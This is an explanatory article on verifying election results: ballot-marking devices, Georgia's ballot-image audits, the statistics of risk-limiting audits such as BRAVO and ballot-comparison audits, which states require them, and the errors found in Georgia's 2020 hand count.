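Some people cannot mark a ballot with a pen. Federal law requires every precinct to have a voting machine that accommodates voters with disabilities (Georgia Recorder, 2025). These machines can enlarge the text, read the ballot aloud or switch languages. Poll workers have to keep the machines working when everyone votes on them. Appel and colleagues concede that poll workers sometimes neglect equipment that few people use, or don't set it up at all, but they argue that this is a reason to maintain it properly, not to have everyone use it.

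Blind voters may also be the least able to check a device. Rivest and Wack noted that blind voters may need software to read the printout back, so a system that is software-independent for most people may not be for blind voters. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that polling places offer a separate offline device to read printouts.

Devices also produce fewer ambiguous marks than voters do by hand, though hand-marked ballots are usually clear. In Minnesota's 2008 US Senate recount, people examined 2.9 million hand-marked ballots, and the state board could not determine the voter's intent on 248 of them, according to Appel and colleagues. That is about one ballot in 10,000, which can still matter in a race as close as that one.

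Defenders also cite voters' own accounts. After the November 2020 election, CEIR, a non-profit that works with election officials, surveyed Georgians who had used the new devices. Ninety percent said they had double-checked the printout, but observers saw far fewer do so. Voters may remember a glance as a check, or give the answer that sounds responsible. The observers' figures are a better guide to how often voters look, but neither method measures how many would have noticed a wrong name.

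In *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019), Wallach, a computer scientist, proposed a check that does not depend on voters. Officials would mark test ballots on the devices at random moments during the election and compare the printouts with their choices. If a device altered 1% of ballots at random, 240 tests would have a 91% chance of catching it. But malicious software could alter only certain ballots, such as those with enlarged text or those of voters who take unusually long. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) argues that testers cannot cover enough combinations of device settings and voter behavior to detect every fault that could change an outcome. If a test did find a misprint, officials would still not know how many other ballots were wrong.

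### Georgia's ballot-image audits

Georgia's results are hard for critics of ballot-marking devices to explain, because the state has checked millions of device-printed ballots and found almost nothing wrong. A 2024 law, Senate Bill 189, called for an audit of every ballot image from that year's general election, and the state has continued the practice. Enhanced Voting's software reads the printed text in the images, and the state compares the result with the official count of the QR codes.

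In November 2024 the audit found discrepancies on 87 of nearly 5.3 million ballots, all but one of them hand-marked, according to Albany CEO's *Ballot-image Audit Upholds Accuracy of QR Codes* (2024). On the other ballot, the count had given a write-in vote to a listed candidate. In November 2026, 14 of the 204 discrepancies were on device-printed sheets.

These results are strong evidence that the codes matched the text, because a device that printed the right name beside the wrong code would have caused a discrepancy on every sheet where it did so. The image audit covered all 1,155 contests in November 2026, according to CBS News. People read ballots in only a small fraction of them.

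The audit cannot show whether a device printed what the voter chose. If a voter touches A and the device puts B in both the text and the code, the scanner counts B, the software reads B, and the audit finds no discrepancy. This also undermines Secretary of State Raffensperger's argument that ballots marked by hand are the likeliest to misstate what the voter wanted. He based it on the June 2026 runoff, in which all 23 discrepancies were on hand-marked ballots. The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) gives the state's projection of about 3,500 such discrepancies in a presidential election.

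Many of the discrepancies were disagreements about faint or misplaced marks. Peach Pundit, a Georgia politics blog, describes a ballot with a dark mark just outside the oval beside one candidate's name. The original count did not treat it as a vote, but the auditors did. If a device had misprinted a vote, however, the audit would have recorded a perfect match. The audit can therefore find the typical fault of hand-marked ballots but not the one critics fear in devices, so comparing the two totals does not show which method is more reliable.

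The software also could not always read the text. In the May 2026 primary, Enhanced Voting sent 23,655 images for manual review. The text on 99 device-printed ballots was still too unclear to interpret, so the QR code was the only usable record of those votes. Those ballots were a tiny share of about two million sheets, but the 2024 law makes the text the official vote.

Andrew Appel, a critic of the devices, objected on the CITP Blog in April 2026 that a hacked scanner could store false images to match its false count. The images then pass through county computers that he considers poorly secured, and counties upload them to the company's server, where its staff could alter them. Raffensperger called the image audits "independent confirmation" in the Georgia Secretary of State's *RLA, Ballot Image Audits of Special Election Confirm Election Outcome*.

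Raffensperger has a point about accidents, because a misconfigured scanner is unlikely to produce a picture that matches its mistake. Appel's objection seems right for deliberate attacks, since anyone who controls the scanner controls both records. People who check the paper ballots would expose false pictures, but only in the contests they audit. Officials could narrow that gap by comparing a random sample of the pictures with the paper ballots.

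The most consequential mistake of 2026 was found without anyone reading a ballot. In Seminole County, the state noticed that about 388 more people had checked in than appeared to have voted, and the county found that it had not uploaded a memory card. The missing votes turned a Democrat's 58-vote lead in a state House race into a 262-vote lead for the Republican, according to International Business Times UK's *That Is Unacceptable*. Appel makes a similar point about 2024, when an image audit found that three counties had included test ballots in their certified results. A simple comparison of totals would also have found the error.

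The 2024 law also banned counting QR codes. Before legislators postponed that ban, Raffensperger planned to keep the existing devices and scanners and comply by having software read the images. Appel called this insecure and probably illegal. He pointed out that Raffensperger had told legislators the readings were for verification, while the written plan described them as tabulation. Counting the text would let voters read what the scanner counts, but they would still have to notice a misprint. The state is now working towards a system based on hand-marked ballots, according to Billard and Emerson of Verified Voting.

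### The German ruling of 2009

On 3 March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the use of paperless voting computers in the 2005 federal election had been unconstitutional. About two million Germans had voted on the computers, which stored votes only electronically, and two voters had challenged their use. The court reasoned that because elections must be public, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the voting and the count reliably and without expert knowledge. It let the election result stand because there was no sign that the machines had failed. The ruling still allowed voting machines if citizens had another way to check the result, such as a paper record.

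This is a stricter test than software independence, which a system can pass even if only specialists can detect an error. Rivest and Wack expected people to grow comfortable with systems that let voters verify the count with cryptography, even without understanding the mathematics, just as people trust secure websites. The German court required more than comfort, so under its standard a cryptographic proof would have difficulty replacing a count that people can watch. Georgia's image audits would too, because a citizen cannot see how a scanner makes an image or how software reads it. A hand count of paper ballots easily meets the standard. Citizens can also watch auditors read a random sample of ballots, but they need some statistics to understand why a few hundred can be enough.

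## Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit can confirm the winner of a contest with millions of voters by checking as few as several hundred ballots. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication, and observers can check it by hand. The audit works only if the set of ballots is complete and shows what the voters chose, which officials have to establish by other means.

### A test with two possible endings

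A risk-limiting audit tests a reported election result by first assuming that the reported winner really lost or tied. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis. Auditors read randomly chosen ballots until the sample would be very surprising if the assumption were true, or until they have counted every ballot.

In a risk-limiting audit, the ballots checked must provide strong evidence that the reported result is correct. If officials have checked too few to provide that evidence, they have to check more. A traditional audit of, say, 1% of precincts has no such requirement, so it may find nothing wrong simply because officials checked too few ballots.

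Lindeman and Stark (2012), who helped develop these audits, explain that a 10% risk limit means that if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. People often misread the limit to mean that 10% of final results are wrong. If the machines named the wrong winner in one contest out of every 1,000, and officials audited every contest at a 10% limit, a wrong winner would survive in at most one contest out of 10,000 on average. Sampling does not put a correct result at risk, because only a full hand count can overturn it.

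### Ballot polling with BRAVO

Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, described a way to run such an audit with nothing from the voting system except the reported result. They call this ballot polling, because it resembles an opinion poll of ballots instead of voters. For two candidates it works as follows:

1. Let s be the reported winner's share of the votes for the two candidates, and set a running number T to 1.
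2. Draw a ballot at random and have people read it.
3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, multiply T by 2s. If it shows a vote for the loser, multiply T by 2(1 − s). Otherwise leave T alone.
4. If T has reached 1/α, where α is the risk limit, stop and accept the reported winner. If not, draw again or count every ballot.

Suppose candidate A reportedly beat candidate B by 60% to 40%, and the risk limit is 10%. Each vote for A multiplies T by 1.2, each vote for B multiplies it by 0.8, and the audit stops when T reaches 10. Ten ballots might go like this:

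| Ballot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| T | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.22 |

Six of the ten votes went to A, matching the reported 60% share, but T has risen only to 1.22. If every ten ballots split the same way, T would pass 10 after about 114 ballots. It would also pass 10 if the first thirteen ballots were all for A. If A had really received only 48% of the vote, T would typically have fallen to about 0.06 after 100 ballots, and officials would be heading for a full hand count.

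The threshold of 1/α works because T behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the contest was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply T by 1.2 or by 0.8, so T stays at 1 on average. If 1,000 gamblers each start with $1, play a fair game and leave if they reach $10, they will have no more than $1,000 between them on average, so no more than 100 of them can be expected to reach $10. In the same way, T has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. If A really lost, T falls on average, and the chance is smaller still.

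*ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) shows that BRAVO's risk limit holds no matter how often auditors check T. With an ordinary statistical test, a researcher who checks after every observation and stops as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more often than the test's stated error rate. When there are more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate T for the winner against each loser and can stop only when every T has reached the threshold.

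BRAVO is inefficient when the machines identify the right winner but report the wrong shares. Suppose A reportedly received 60% but really received 54%. With these multipliers, T tends to shrink whenever A's true share is below about 55%, so the audit would probably end in an unnecessary full hand count that confirmed A. Stark's newer method, ALPHA, estimates the winner's share from the ballots already drawn instead of relying on the reported figure. In some of his examples, it needs a sample about 100,000 times smaller.

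### How many ballots a sample needs

The number of ballots depends mainly on the margin m, the winner's lead as a share of the vote. Since 2s equals 1 + m and 2(1 − s) equals 1 − m, each ballot raises the logarithm of T by about m²/2 on average when the reported shares are right. T has to climb from 1 to 1/α, so the expected sample is roughly

n = 2 ln(1/α) / m²

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the 60–40 contest, m is 0.2 and the formula gives 115 ballots, close to the 114 found above. Halving the margin quadruples the work. The risk limit matters much less, since tightening it from 10% to 5% adds only about 30%.

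The formula does not include the number of people who voted. Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1% of the vote in California in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculated that auditors could have confirmed his win there by checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots. According to Lindeman and colleagues, half of 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008 would have needed an expected sample of 307 ballots or fewer.

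A ballot-comparison audit, in which people check the machine's reading of each sampled ballot, needs a sample of roughly 2.08 ln(1/α)/m ballots. The table shows both at a 10% risk limit.

| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 115 | 24 |
| 10% | 460 | 48 |
| 2% | 11,500 | 240 |
| 1% | 46,000 | 480 |
| 0.26% | 681,000 | 1,840 |

The last row uses a margin of 0.0026, roughly Joe Biden's lead in Georgia in 2020. The polling figure is 4.605 divided by 0.0026², and the comparison figure is 4.79 divided by 0.0026, so a comparison audit would examine about 1/370 as many ballots.

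According to the Carter Center, VotingWorks, the non-profit that makes Georgia's audit software, Arlo, estimated before the 2020 hand count that the state would need to sample about 1.5 million ballots, a quarter of all votes cast. That is about twice the 681,000 in the table, largely because of how officials draw ballots in practice.

The formula assumes that auditors update T after every ballot and stop once it reaches 10. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues note in *Minerva* that BRAVO was designed to draw ballots one at a time. Staff in 159 counties cannot work that way, so they retrieve a large round of ballots together and calculate T at the end. After 681,000 ballots, T would be as likely to be below 10 as above it. If it were below, the counties would have to draw another round. By the same arithmetic, an 80% chance of finishing in one round requires about 1.5 million ballots, which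 may be how VotingWorks reached its figure.

Finding 1.5 million particular ballots is slower than counting all of them, so Georgia counted them all. One of the two US Senate contests on the same ballot would have been far easier to audit. Based on pre-election polls, VotingWorks expected to need only about 1,900 ballots for it, which corresponds to a lead of about five points.

### Comparing each ballot with the machine's record

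Ballot polling needs many ballots because each one is weak evidence of who won. In a close contest, almost half the sample will be votes for the loser even when the result is right. In a comparison audit, people check individual paper ballots against the voting system's record of each one. A working scanner should almost never give one candidate's vote to another, so even a few such errors stand out.

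If the reported winner really lost, the scanner must have misread at least a fraction m/2 of the ballots, since moving one vote from B to A changes the margin by two. The chance that n random ballots include none of the misread ones is then at most (1 − m/2)ⁿ. This falls to α when n is about 2 ln(1/α)/m. Using 2.08 instead of 2 allows for some errors in the sample.

An audit needs a larger sample when it finds that the machine count overstated the winner's lead. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit, auditors who find no errors can stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the margin written as a fraction. Each ballot on which the machine overstated the lead by one vote adds 1.4/m ballots to the sample. This happens, for example, when the machine counts a vote for the winner although the voter marked two names. Each ballot on which the machine gave the loser's vote to the winner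 adds 7/m. With a 5% margin, the sample is 96 ballots if there are no errors, and each error adds 28 ballots if it is the first kind or 140 if it is the second. With a 0.26% margin, a single error of the second kind would add about 2,700 ballots to an error-free sample of about 1,850.

Auditors can compare a paper ballot with the machine's reading of it only if the voting system keeps a separate record for each ballot and officials can match that record to the sheet. According to VotingWorks (2023), counties must keep the ballots in the order in which they scanned them, preferably with a unique number printed on each sheet during scanning, and only high-speed tabulators can produce such linked records.

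Georgia's ballots carry no identifier, so the state could only plan for ballot polling in 2020. Keeping a polling-place scanner's records in the order they were scanned would also threaten privacy, because someone who had watched the queue could work out how each person voted.

### Batch comparison in Georgia, 2022 and 2024

After 2020, Georgia switched to comparing whole batches of ballots. The scanners already report a subtotal for each batch, such as a stack of absentee ballots or the contents of one polling-place scanner. Auditors first check that the subtotals add up to the reported result. They then pick batches at random, count every ballot in them by hand and compare the totals. If the machine recorded 110 votes for A and 90 for B, and people count 108 and 91, the machine overstated A's lead by three votes. The audit can stop when the sampled batches make it unlikely enough that errors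 across all batches could erase A's lead.

VotingWorks described Georgia's 2022 audit as the first official statewide audit of this type in the nation. Counties hand-counted 328 batches in the contest for secretary of state, at a 5% risk limit, and 279 matched the machine totals exactly (Georgia Secretary of State, *Georgia’s 2022 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Results*, 2022). In 2024 they counted 442 batches in the presidential contest, and 381 matched (Georgia Secretary of State, *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy*, 2024). Both audits confirmed the reported winner.

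The office attributed most of the differences to people miscounting. If that is right, the counters made a mistake in roughly one batch in seven. Such mistakes do not usually weaken the audit, because the calculation treats the hand count as correct. If people undercount the winner's votes, the auditors may have to count more batches than necessary. Mistakes that hid a real machine error would be dangerous, but they would have to match it closely in batch after batch.

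The hand count of one batch in 2022 had 11 more votes each for the first- and second-placed candidates and 4 more for the third, a larger difference than the office expected. The county's election superintendent concluded that staff had probably mixed test ballots in with the real ones. Test ballots should carry an identifying mark such as a watermark, but these did not, so the counters could not have told them apart from real ballots. The extra votes left the gap between the top two unchanged, but the counters would also have been unable to recognize 26 unmarked ballots that someone had slipped in for a single candidate.

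Counting whole batches is laborious. Lindeman and Stark note that a random sample of 100 single ballots can be almost as informative as a sample of 100 entire precincts. If Georgia could compare single ballots, it would need only about 310 of them to audit a contest with a 2% margin at a 5% risk limit. Election workers hand-counted more than a million ballots for the 20 contests the state audited in November 2026, and the hand counts matched the reported results on 99.98% of the choices voters could make, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

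### The dice and the software

Officials need a random sample that nobody could have predicted or rigged, so Georgia and other states roll dice in public. Letting staff choose ballots "at random" does not meet this need, and neither does drawing slips of paper, because observers cannot tell whether someone mixed the slips properly. In November 2026, ten Pennsylvania officials took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

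A program turns this number, the seed, into a long list of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same list, and a slightly different seed gives a completely different one. The ballot manifest then links each number to a sheet of paper. In Lindeman and Stark's example, three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots. If the program produces 254, the auditors fetch the 24th ballot in the second batch, because the first batch accounts for numbers 1 to 230.

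Officials should finalize the ballot manifest and the machine's subtotals before they roll dice to choose which batches to count by hand. Otherwise, someone who knew which batches would be counted could correct the false subtotals in those batches and move the false votes into batches that nobody would count. Georgia guards against this with a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the subtotals file that changes if anyone alters the file. An official posts the fingerprint on Twitter, so anyone can later check the published file against it.

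Going by the dates in the 2024 release, the audit began on a Thursday and the fingerprint appeared the next day. Posting it before the roll would have given stronger protection.

A program such as Arlo chooses the ballots and calculates when the audit can stop, but other people can repeat everything it does. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can use a different program to produce the list of ballots. They can also redo the calculation from the hand tallies, which for BRAVO takes only a pocket calculator. If Arlo had a fault or a hacker had altered it, its results would differ from theirs. Nobody has to trust the software as long as officials publish what it used and somebody outside the election office checks the results.

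Merced County, California, audited two city contests in 2011. The county's voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so a graduate student, Kai Wang, wrote software that read images of all 7,120 ballots. His program found the same winners as the official system, with slightly higher totals. The auditors then compared 198 randomly drawn paper ballots with the program's readings, and all of them matched. Each of the four people present had contributed two digits to the seed for the random draw.

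The official system and Wang's program produced the same winners, so evidence that his program had the winners right also supported the official result. If the program had been badly wrong, the comparison would probably have revealed it.

### When the ballots are wrong or missing

A risk-limiting audit's guarantee concerns what the paper ballots show. Maryland's law, the General Assembly's *House Bill 426* (2025), defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit stops early when a full hand count of the paper would find a different winner from the electronic count. The definition doesn't cover what voters intended or whether any ballots are missing.

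Suppose the machines report 5,050 votes for A and 4,950 for B, but staff have overlooked a box of 400 ballots that nobody scanned or listed in the manifest. The box holds 130 votes for A and 270 for B, so B really won by 40 votes. The auditors can draw only from the 10,000 ballots in the manifest, and even a full hand count of those would confirm A as the winner. The audit therefore has no chance of correcting the result, although a 10% risk limit is meant to ensure at least a 90% chance.

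Misprinted ballots that voters failed to notice defeat an audit in the same way.

Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner therefore proposed "evidence-based elections." Officials begin with a trustworthy paper record of the votes. They then do a compliance audit to check whether staff followed the procedures that protect the paper and whether the ballots are still complete and unaltered. A risk-limiting audit makes sense only after that. Stark and Wagner argued that states should regulate this evidence more and the voting equipment less. Certifying a scanner before an election cannot prove that it counted correctly on election day, but good evidence can show who won even if the scanner failed.

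In the example above, a compliance audit would compare the 10,400 voters who checked in with the 10,000 ballots in the manifest. The same comparison exposed Seminole County's missing memory card in 2026. Auditors can also check the manifest by counting the ballots in each batch they sample. If a ballot listed in the manifest can't be found, the safe course is to count it as a vote for the loser, so that missing ballots prolong the audit. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) includes a version of BRAVO with a step for such ballots.

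Lindeman and Stark write that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots. Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2023) add that without a trustworthy record, no audit can show that the reported winners really won.

Stark does not trust machine-marked ballots to record what voters wanted. Most Georgia voters mark their ballots on touchscreens, so by his standard the state's 2022 and 2024 audits could show that the scanners had counted the ballots correctly but could not confirm the winners. His standard seems too strict for contests won by several points, because enough misprinted ballots to change the result would probably have drawn complaints.

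### Which states require the audits

Colorado was the first state to use risk-limiting audits routinely, starting in 2017. Lindeman and Stark wrote in 2012 that state law would require them from 2014, and VotingWorks says implementing them took eight years. California counties such as Merced had run trials earlier.

By June 2026, sixteen states ran, allowed or were testing risk-limiting audits, but only seven required them, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026).

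| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| State law requires them | Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas, Virginia |
| Officials run them without such a law | Pennsylvania |
| The state allows them | California, Ohio, Oregon, Washington |
| The state has a pilot programme | Connecticut, Indiana, Michigan, New Jersey |

Texas joined the first group most recently. Its requirement covers elections after 31 August 2026 that include a statewide contest, according to Verified Voting, so November's was the first general election under it. Connecticut will be next, under a law Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026 that introduces the audits for state elections and a pilot for municipal ones. In comments on the bill, Verified Voting gave its starting date as 1 January 2027.

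Counts of the states that require risk-limiting audits vary by source. In a federal survey of state election offices for 2024, which the Election Assistance Commission (2026) has since corrected, 24% reported requiring one, or about nine of the 38 states that seem to have answered. Only five of the seven states in the table had their requirement in force by then. Some of the other states that reported a requirement may have counted audits that officials order without a statute, as they do in Pennsylvania.

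States also differ in how many contests they audit, and the risk limit applies only to the contests audited. In a general election, Colorado's secretary of state picks at least one statewide contest and at least one other contest for each county, according to Verified Voting. One county is exempt because it counts its ballots by hand. Colorado's November 2026 audit found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

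Maryland's law also requires audits of at least one statewide contest and one local contest in each county. Before 2025, the state's audits could finish as late as 120 days after the election and could not affect the certified result. Now the state must finish the audit before completing certification. If the reported winner turns out to be wrong, the board responsible has three days to investigate and must then correct the result.

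## Georgia's 2020 hand count

Georgia's first statewide risk-limiting audit, in November 2020, became a hand count of every ballot in the presidential contest. It confirmed that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump and uncovered several thousand votes missing from the machine totals. The counters also made mistakes affecting thousands of votes in Fulton County alone, though most of the errors cancelled out in the final figures.

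### From a sample to a full count

In September 2020 the State Election Board, which writes Georgia's election rules, ordered a statewide audit with a 10% risk limit after every November election in an even-numbered year. It left the choice of contest to the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger. On 11 November he chose the presidential contest, in which Biden led by 0.3%, although the special election for a US Senate seat would have been far easier to audit.

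The estimated sample of 1.5 million ballots was about 30% of the five million cast, though the Carter Center gives a quarter. To draw the sample, workers would have had to find particular ballots, such as the 823rd in a precinct's box, and some boxes held more than 2,000. According to the Center, Stark thinks that counting every ballot can become easier once the sample reaches 10–20%. The state had nine days until certification, and many election workers were new. In *Georgia's 2020 audit is complete*, Adida (2020), writing for VotingWorks, which he heads, also gave the size of the sample as the reason for the full count.

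The Carter Center also gives a political reason for the full count. Hardly anyone in Georgia had explained risk-limiting audits to the parties or the public, and many voters already suspected fraud. People would probably have distrusted even a well-run sample, whereas anyone can understand a count of all the ballots.

The decision had a useful side effect, because a full count gave every county a number to compare with the machines'.

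### How the count worked

Counties had less than 48 hours to prepare. Raffensperger's office and VotingWorks made a one-hour training video overnight, while county officials looked for large rooms in courthouses, schools and warehouses.

The video showed how two-person teams, called audit boards, were to count the ballots. Staff at a check-in table logged out a sealed container of ballots, and a runner carried it to a team. One member picked up a ballot and read out the candidate's name. The other confirmed it and put the ballot on that candidate's pile. They counted each pile in tens, stacking the tens crosswise so they were easy to add up, and wrote the totals on a paper form called a batch sheet. They then resealed the container and returned it. Data-entry staff, who were also supposed to work in pairs, typed the totals into VotingWorks' Arlo software.

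Audit boards set aside ballots with write-in names, staff-made copies of damaged ballots, and ballots whose marks the counters found unclear. These went to a vote review panel of one Republican and one Democrat. The county's election superintendent joined the panel if its members disagreed, which they rarely did. Carter Center monitors in 16 counties described the members as friendly and cooperative.

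The counters did not know how the machines had divided a batch between the candidates, so they could not steer a doubtful pile towards the machine result. This removed one way that people's expectations can bias a check.

Each party could have at least two monitors on the floor, plus one for every ten additional audit boards, and the public watched from behind a rope. The Carter Center sent 52 monitors to 25 counties that had cast about 60% of the vote. The Center's monitors saw Republican monitors interfere or behave with hostility in nine counties, for example by leaning over the counters. Few people disputed the sorting. A Republican monitor claimed only once that a Trump ballot was in Biden's pile, and a supervisor found no error. In Glynn, Hall and Muscogee counties, where the parties helped to staff the audit boards, the Center recorded only one incident with an uncooperative monitor.

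### Five figures for Biden's lead

VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) gives the official result. Teams in all 159 counties counted about five million ballots in 41,881 batches. They found 2,475,141 votes for Biden, 2,462,857 for Trump and 62,587 for Jo Jorgensen, the Libertarian candidate. The total number of votes differed from the machine count by 0.1053% and the margin by 0.0099%. No county's margin was off by more than 0.73%, and 103 counties were within 0.05%.

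The 0.0099% figure makes the machines' first count look more accurate than it was. It comes to about 500 votes, which matches the difference between Biden's lead of 12,284 in the hand count and a machine-count lead of 12,781. But the machine-count lead was 12,781 only after four counties had added votes found during the hand count, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported at the time. Those votes had cut Biden's lead by 1,375, so his original machine-count lead was about 14,150, nearly 1,900 votes more than his lead in the hand count.

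| Count | Biden's lead |
|---|---|
| First machine count | About 14,150 |
| Machine count with the found votes added, 18 November | 12,781 |
| Hand count, published 19 November | 12,284 |
| First certified result, 20 November | 12,670 |
| Machine recount, certified 7 December | 11,779 |

The two certified figures come from the State of Georgia's *Certificate of Ascertainment* (2020), which names the state's presidential electors, and from its later amendment. The 12,670 figure already includes the found votes, although newspapers have sometimes called it the initial count. The state certified the corrected machine count, not the hand tally.

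The hand count found 634 more votes for Biden than the certified result and 1,020 more for Trump. People often find more valid votes than scanners do because they can interpret faint or misplaced marks. In Georgia, some of the increase also came from batches that staff entered twice.

The later machine recount produced 766 fewer votes than the first certified result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After third count, Georgia again certifies Biden's election win* (2020). Biden's lead fell by 891 votes. It fell by 939 in Fulton County, so it rose by only 48 across the other 158 counties combined.

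### The uncounted votes

Four counties had left votes out of their first totals. 11Alive's *Here's what happened in the four counties* gives the figures from Raffensperger's office.

| County | Trump | Biden | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd | 1,643 | 865 | Ballots never scanned, or a memory card not uploaded (accounts differ) |
| Fayette | 1,577 | 1,128 | Memory card not uploaded |
| Walton | 225 | 49 | Memory card not uploaded |
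| Douglas | 128 | 156 | Memory card not uploaded |

In Fayette County, workers at an early-voting site in a library had replaced a memory card that was nearly full. On election night, staff uploaded one card for each early-voting site and forgot the one the workers had taken out. It held 2,755 votes, including those for Jorgensen and write-in candidates, according to WABE's *Fayette County Also Finds Previously Uncounted Votes*. The county discovered the mistake when its hand count was more than 2,700 votes above the machine total.

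Officials disagreed about why Floyd County had missed votes. Gabriel Sterling, who managed the state's voting system, said that a scanner failed at an early-voting site on 24 October, and that staff took the ballots to county headquarters to scan them but forgot. Melanie Conrad of the county elections board replied that Sterling had confused two incidents. In her account, the missing votes were on memory cards that nobody had uploaded, and the machines had already counted the ballots Sterling described. The Carter Center describes a jammed scanner with a corrupted card. The state and county settled the matter by rescanning every ballot from that site. If Sterling or the Carter Center is right, Floyd had no usable electronic record of those votes, and only the paper could have recovered them.

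Election staff could have caught these errors without a paper count. State data already showed clear gaps between ballots cast and votes recorded in Fayette and Floyd, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, and the chairman of Fayette's elections board admitted staff should have noticed. Sterling said the old system had flagged a missing card with "obnoxious" colors, while the new one used discreet checkboxes. Fayette had certified its result before the hand count began, so its canvass had missed an error that comparing those two totals would have revealed.

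Still, the hand count caught these errors, and an ordinary sample might not have. Auditors who draw individual ballots to test who won do not add up each county's votes, so they would have found the missing votes only if someone had checked the ballot manifest against the machine totals.

### Batches that came up short

Machine counts sometimes exposed errors in the hand count. In one county, three teams counted the same batch, and each came up 20 ballots short. Officials went back to the warehouse and found the 20 ballots stuck inside the scanner's ballot box. In another county, a batch was 44 ballots short after repeated counts, and staff found the missing ballots in the tray where the scanner drops ballots with write-in votes. The scanners had presumably already read these ballots, so without the expected numbers the hand count would have missed 64 votes.

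A third batch was also 20 ballots short after a recount, and an election official told the audit board to sign the manifest and move on. According to one of 509 reports by monitors, another audit board copied the manifest's total onto its batch sheet without recounting.

The state had given counties no instructions for using the manifest in a full count. Carter Center monitors saw audit boards in six counties compare their totals with the manifest or the scanner's total. This comparison guards against lost ballots only if staff look for them.

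### Procedures and seals

Monitors reported departures from the official procedure in 18 of the 23 counties for which they filed such reports. Some counters did not read out the names. In some pairs, one person sorted while the other counted, or each worked through a separate pile, so only one person saw each ballot. Others counted in groups of 20 or 25. The Center noticed no effect on the quality of the count, but its monitors did not recount any batches.

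Large containers caused much of the trouble. Monitors in 11 counties reported problems with them, and those in two counties saw teams spend up to four hours on a single box. Tired counters made errors and had to start again. Counties also brought in inexperienced people as the deadline approached. Clayton County went from 10 audit boards to 28, and Fulton had as many as 174.

The seals could not reliably show whether anyone had opened a container. Many were strips of tape, sometimes signed, and some boxes had so many layers that a monitor could not tell who had opened them or when. One taped box had a hole big enough for a hand. In one Atlanta-area county, an open box sat under a table during lunch, while in another, police roped off the tables and stood guard. The Center concluded that ballot security held up overall. Its best evidence for this was that monitors and election staff were in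 the room.

### Fulton County's batch sheets

Joe Rossi, a voter from another county, compared Fulton's published batch sheets with the state's spreadsheet and found 36 inconsistencies. Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, reviewed them and in November 2021 asked the State Election Board to investigate.

The state's investigators concluded that Rossi was right about the mistakes and that they were unintentional. Staff had mislabelled some batches, entered others twice and misread a handwritten 47 as 97. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in 2022 that several batches showed 100 votes for Biden and none for Trump. An investigator thought a team might have split a batch by candidate and recorded each pile as a separate batch. If so, other entries should have shown 100 votes for Trump and none for Biden.

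The county blamed slow software and having only six days to count 524,000 ballots. When staff could not tell whether Arlo had saved a batch, they sometimes entered it again. In the Georgia State Election Board's *Consent Order*, approved in June 2023, the county denied willful misconduct but accepted that there was evidence it had broken the state's audit rule. It also agreed to written procedures, and staff now check the list of batches against the stored ballots and the number of voters before an audit begins. VotingWorks promised that Arlo would reject duplicate batches and flag missing ones.

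The order's reasoning about the outcome is partly circular. The board wrote that the errors did not affect Fulton's result because the audit had confirmed it, but the errors occurred in that audit. The comparison with the machine count is better evidence.

Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, found errors of the opposite kind. He counted 1,927 Fulton batch sheets in the images the state had published, but only 1,916 Fulton rows in the state's spreadsheet. He identified eleven missing sheets, which recorded 2,288 votes for Biden, 1,582 for Trump and 65 for Jorgensen. None of these votes were in the audit's reported totals.

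### How errors cancel out

Suppose one team records 93 votes for Biden and 4 for Trump, and nobody enters the sheet. Another team records 92 for Biden and 6 for Trump, and someone enters that sheet twice. Biden's total is one vote too low and Trump's is two too high. The two mistakes involve 195 votes but change the margin by only three.

Something similar happened across Fulton County. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution estimated that the errors investigators identified in the hand count had given Biden roughly 3,000 extra votes. Yet the hand count gave him only 35 more votes than the first machine count did, and the county's margin moved 345 votes towards Trump. If the machine count was about right, the hand count must also have missed nearly 3,000 Biden votes. The 2,288 on Stark's missing sheets would explain most of them.

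This also weakens one of Stark's figures. He adds the missing sheets to Fulton's hand total and concludes that it differed from the machine total by 4,569 votes, or 0.87%, above the state's reported maximum of 0.73%. But he doesn't subtract the batches that staff entered twice, although he suspects there were some. Correcting both kinds of error would probably make the difference smaller.

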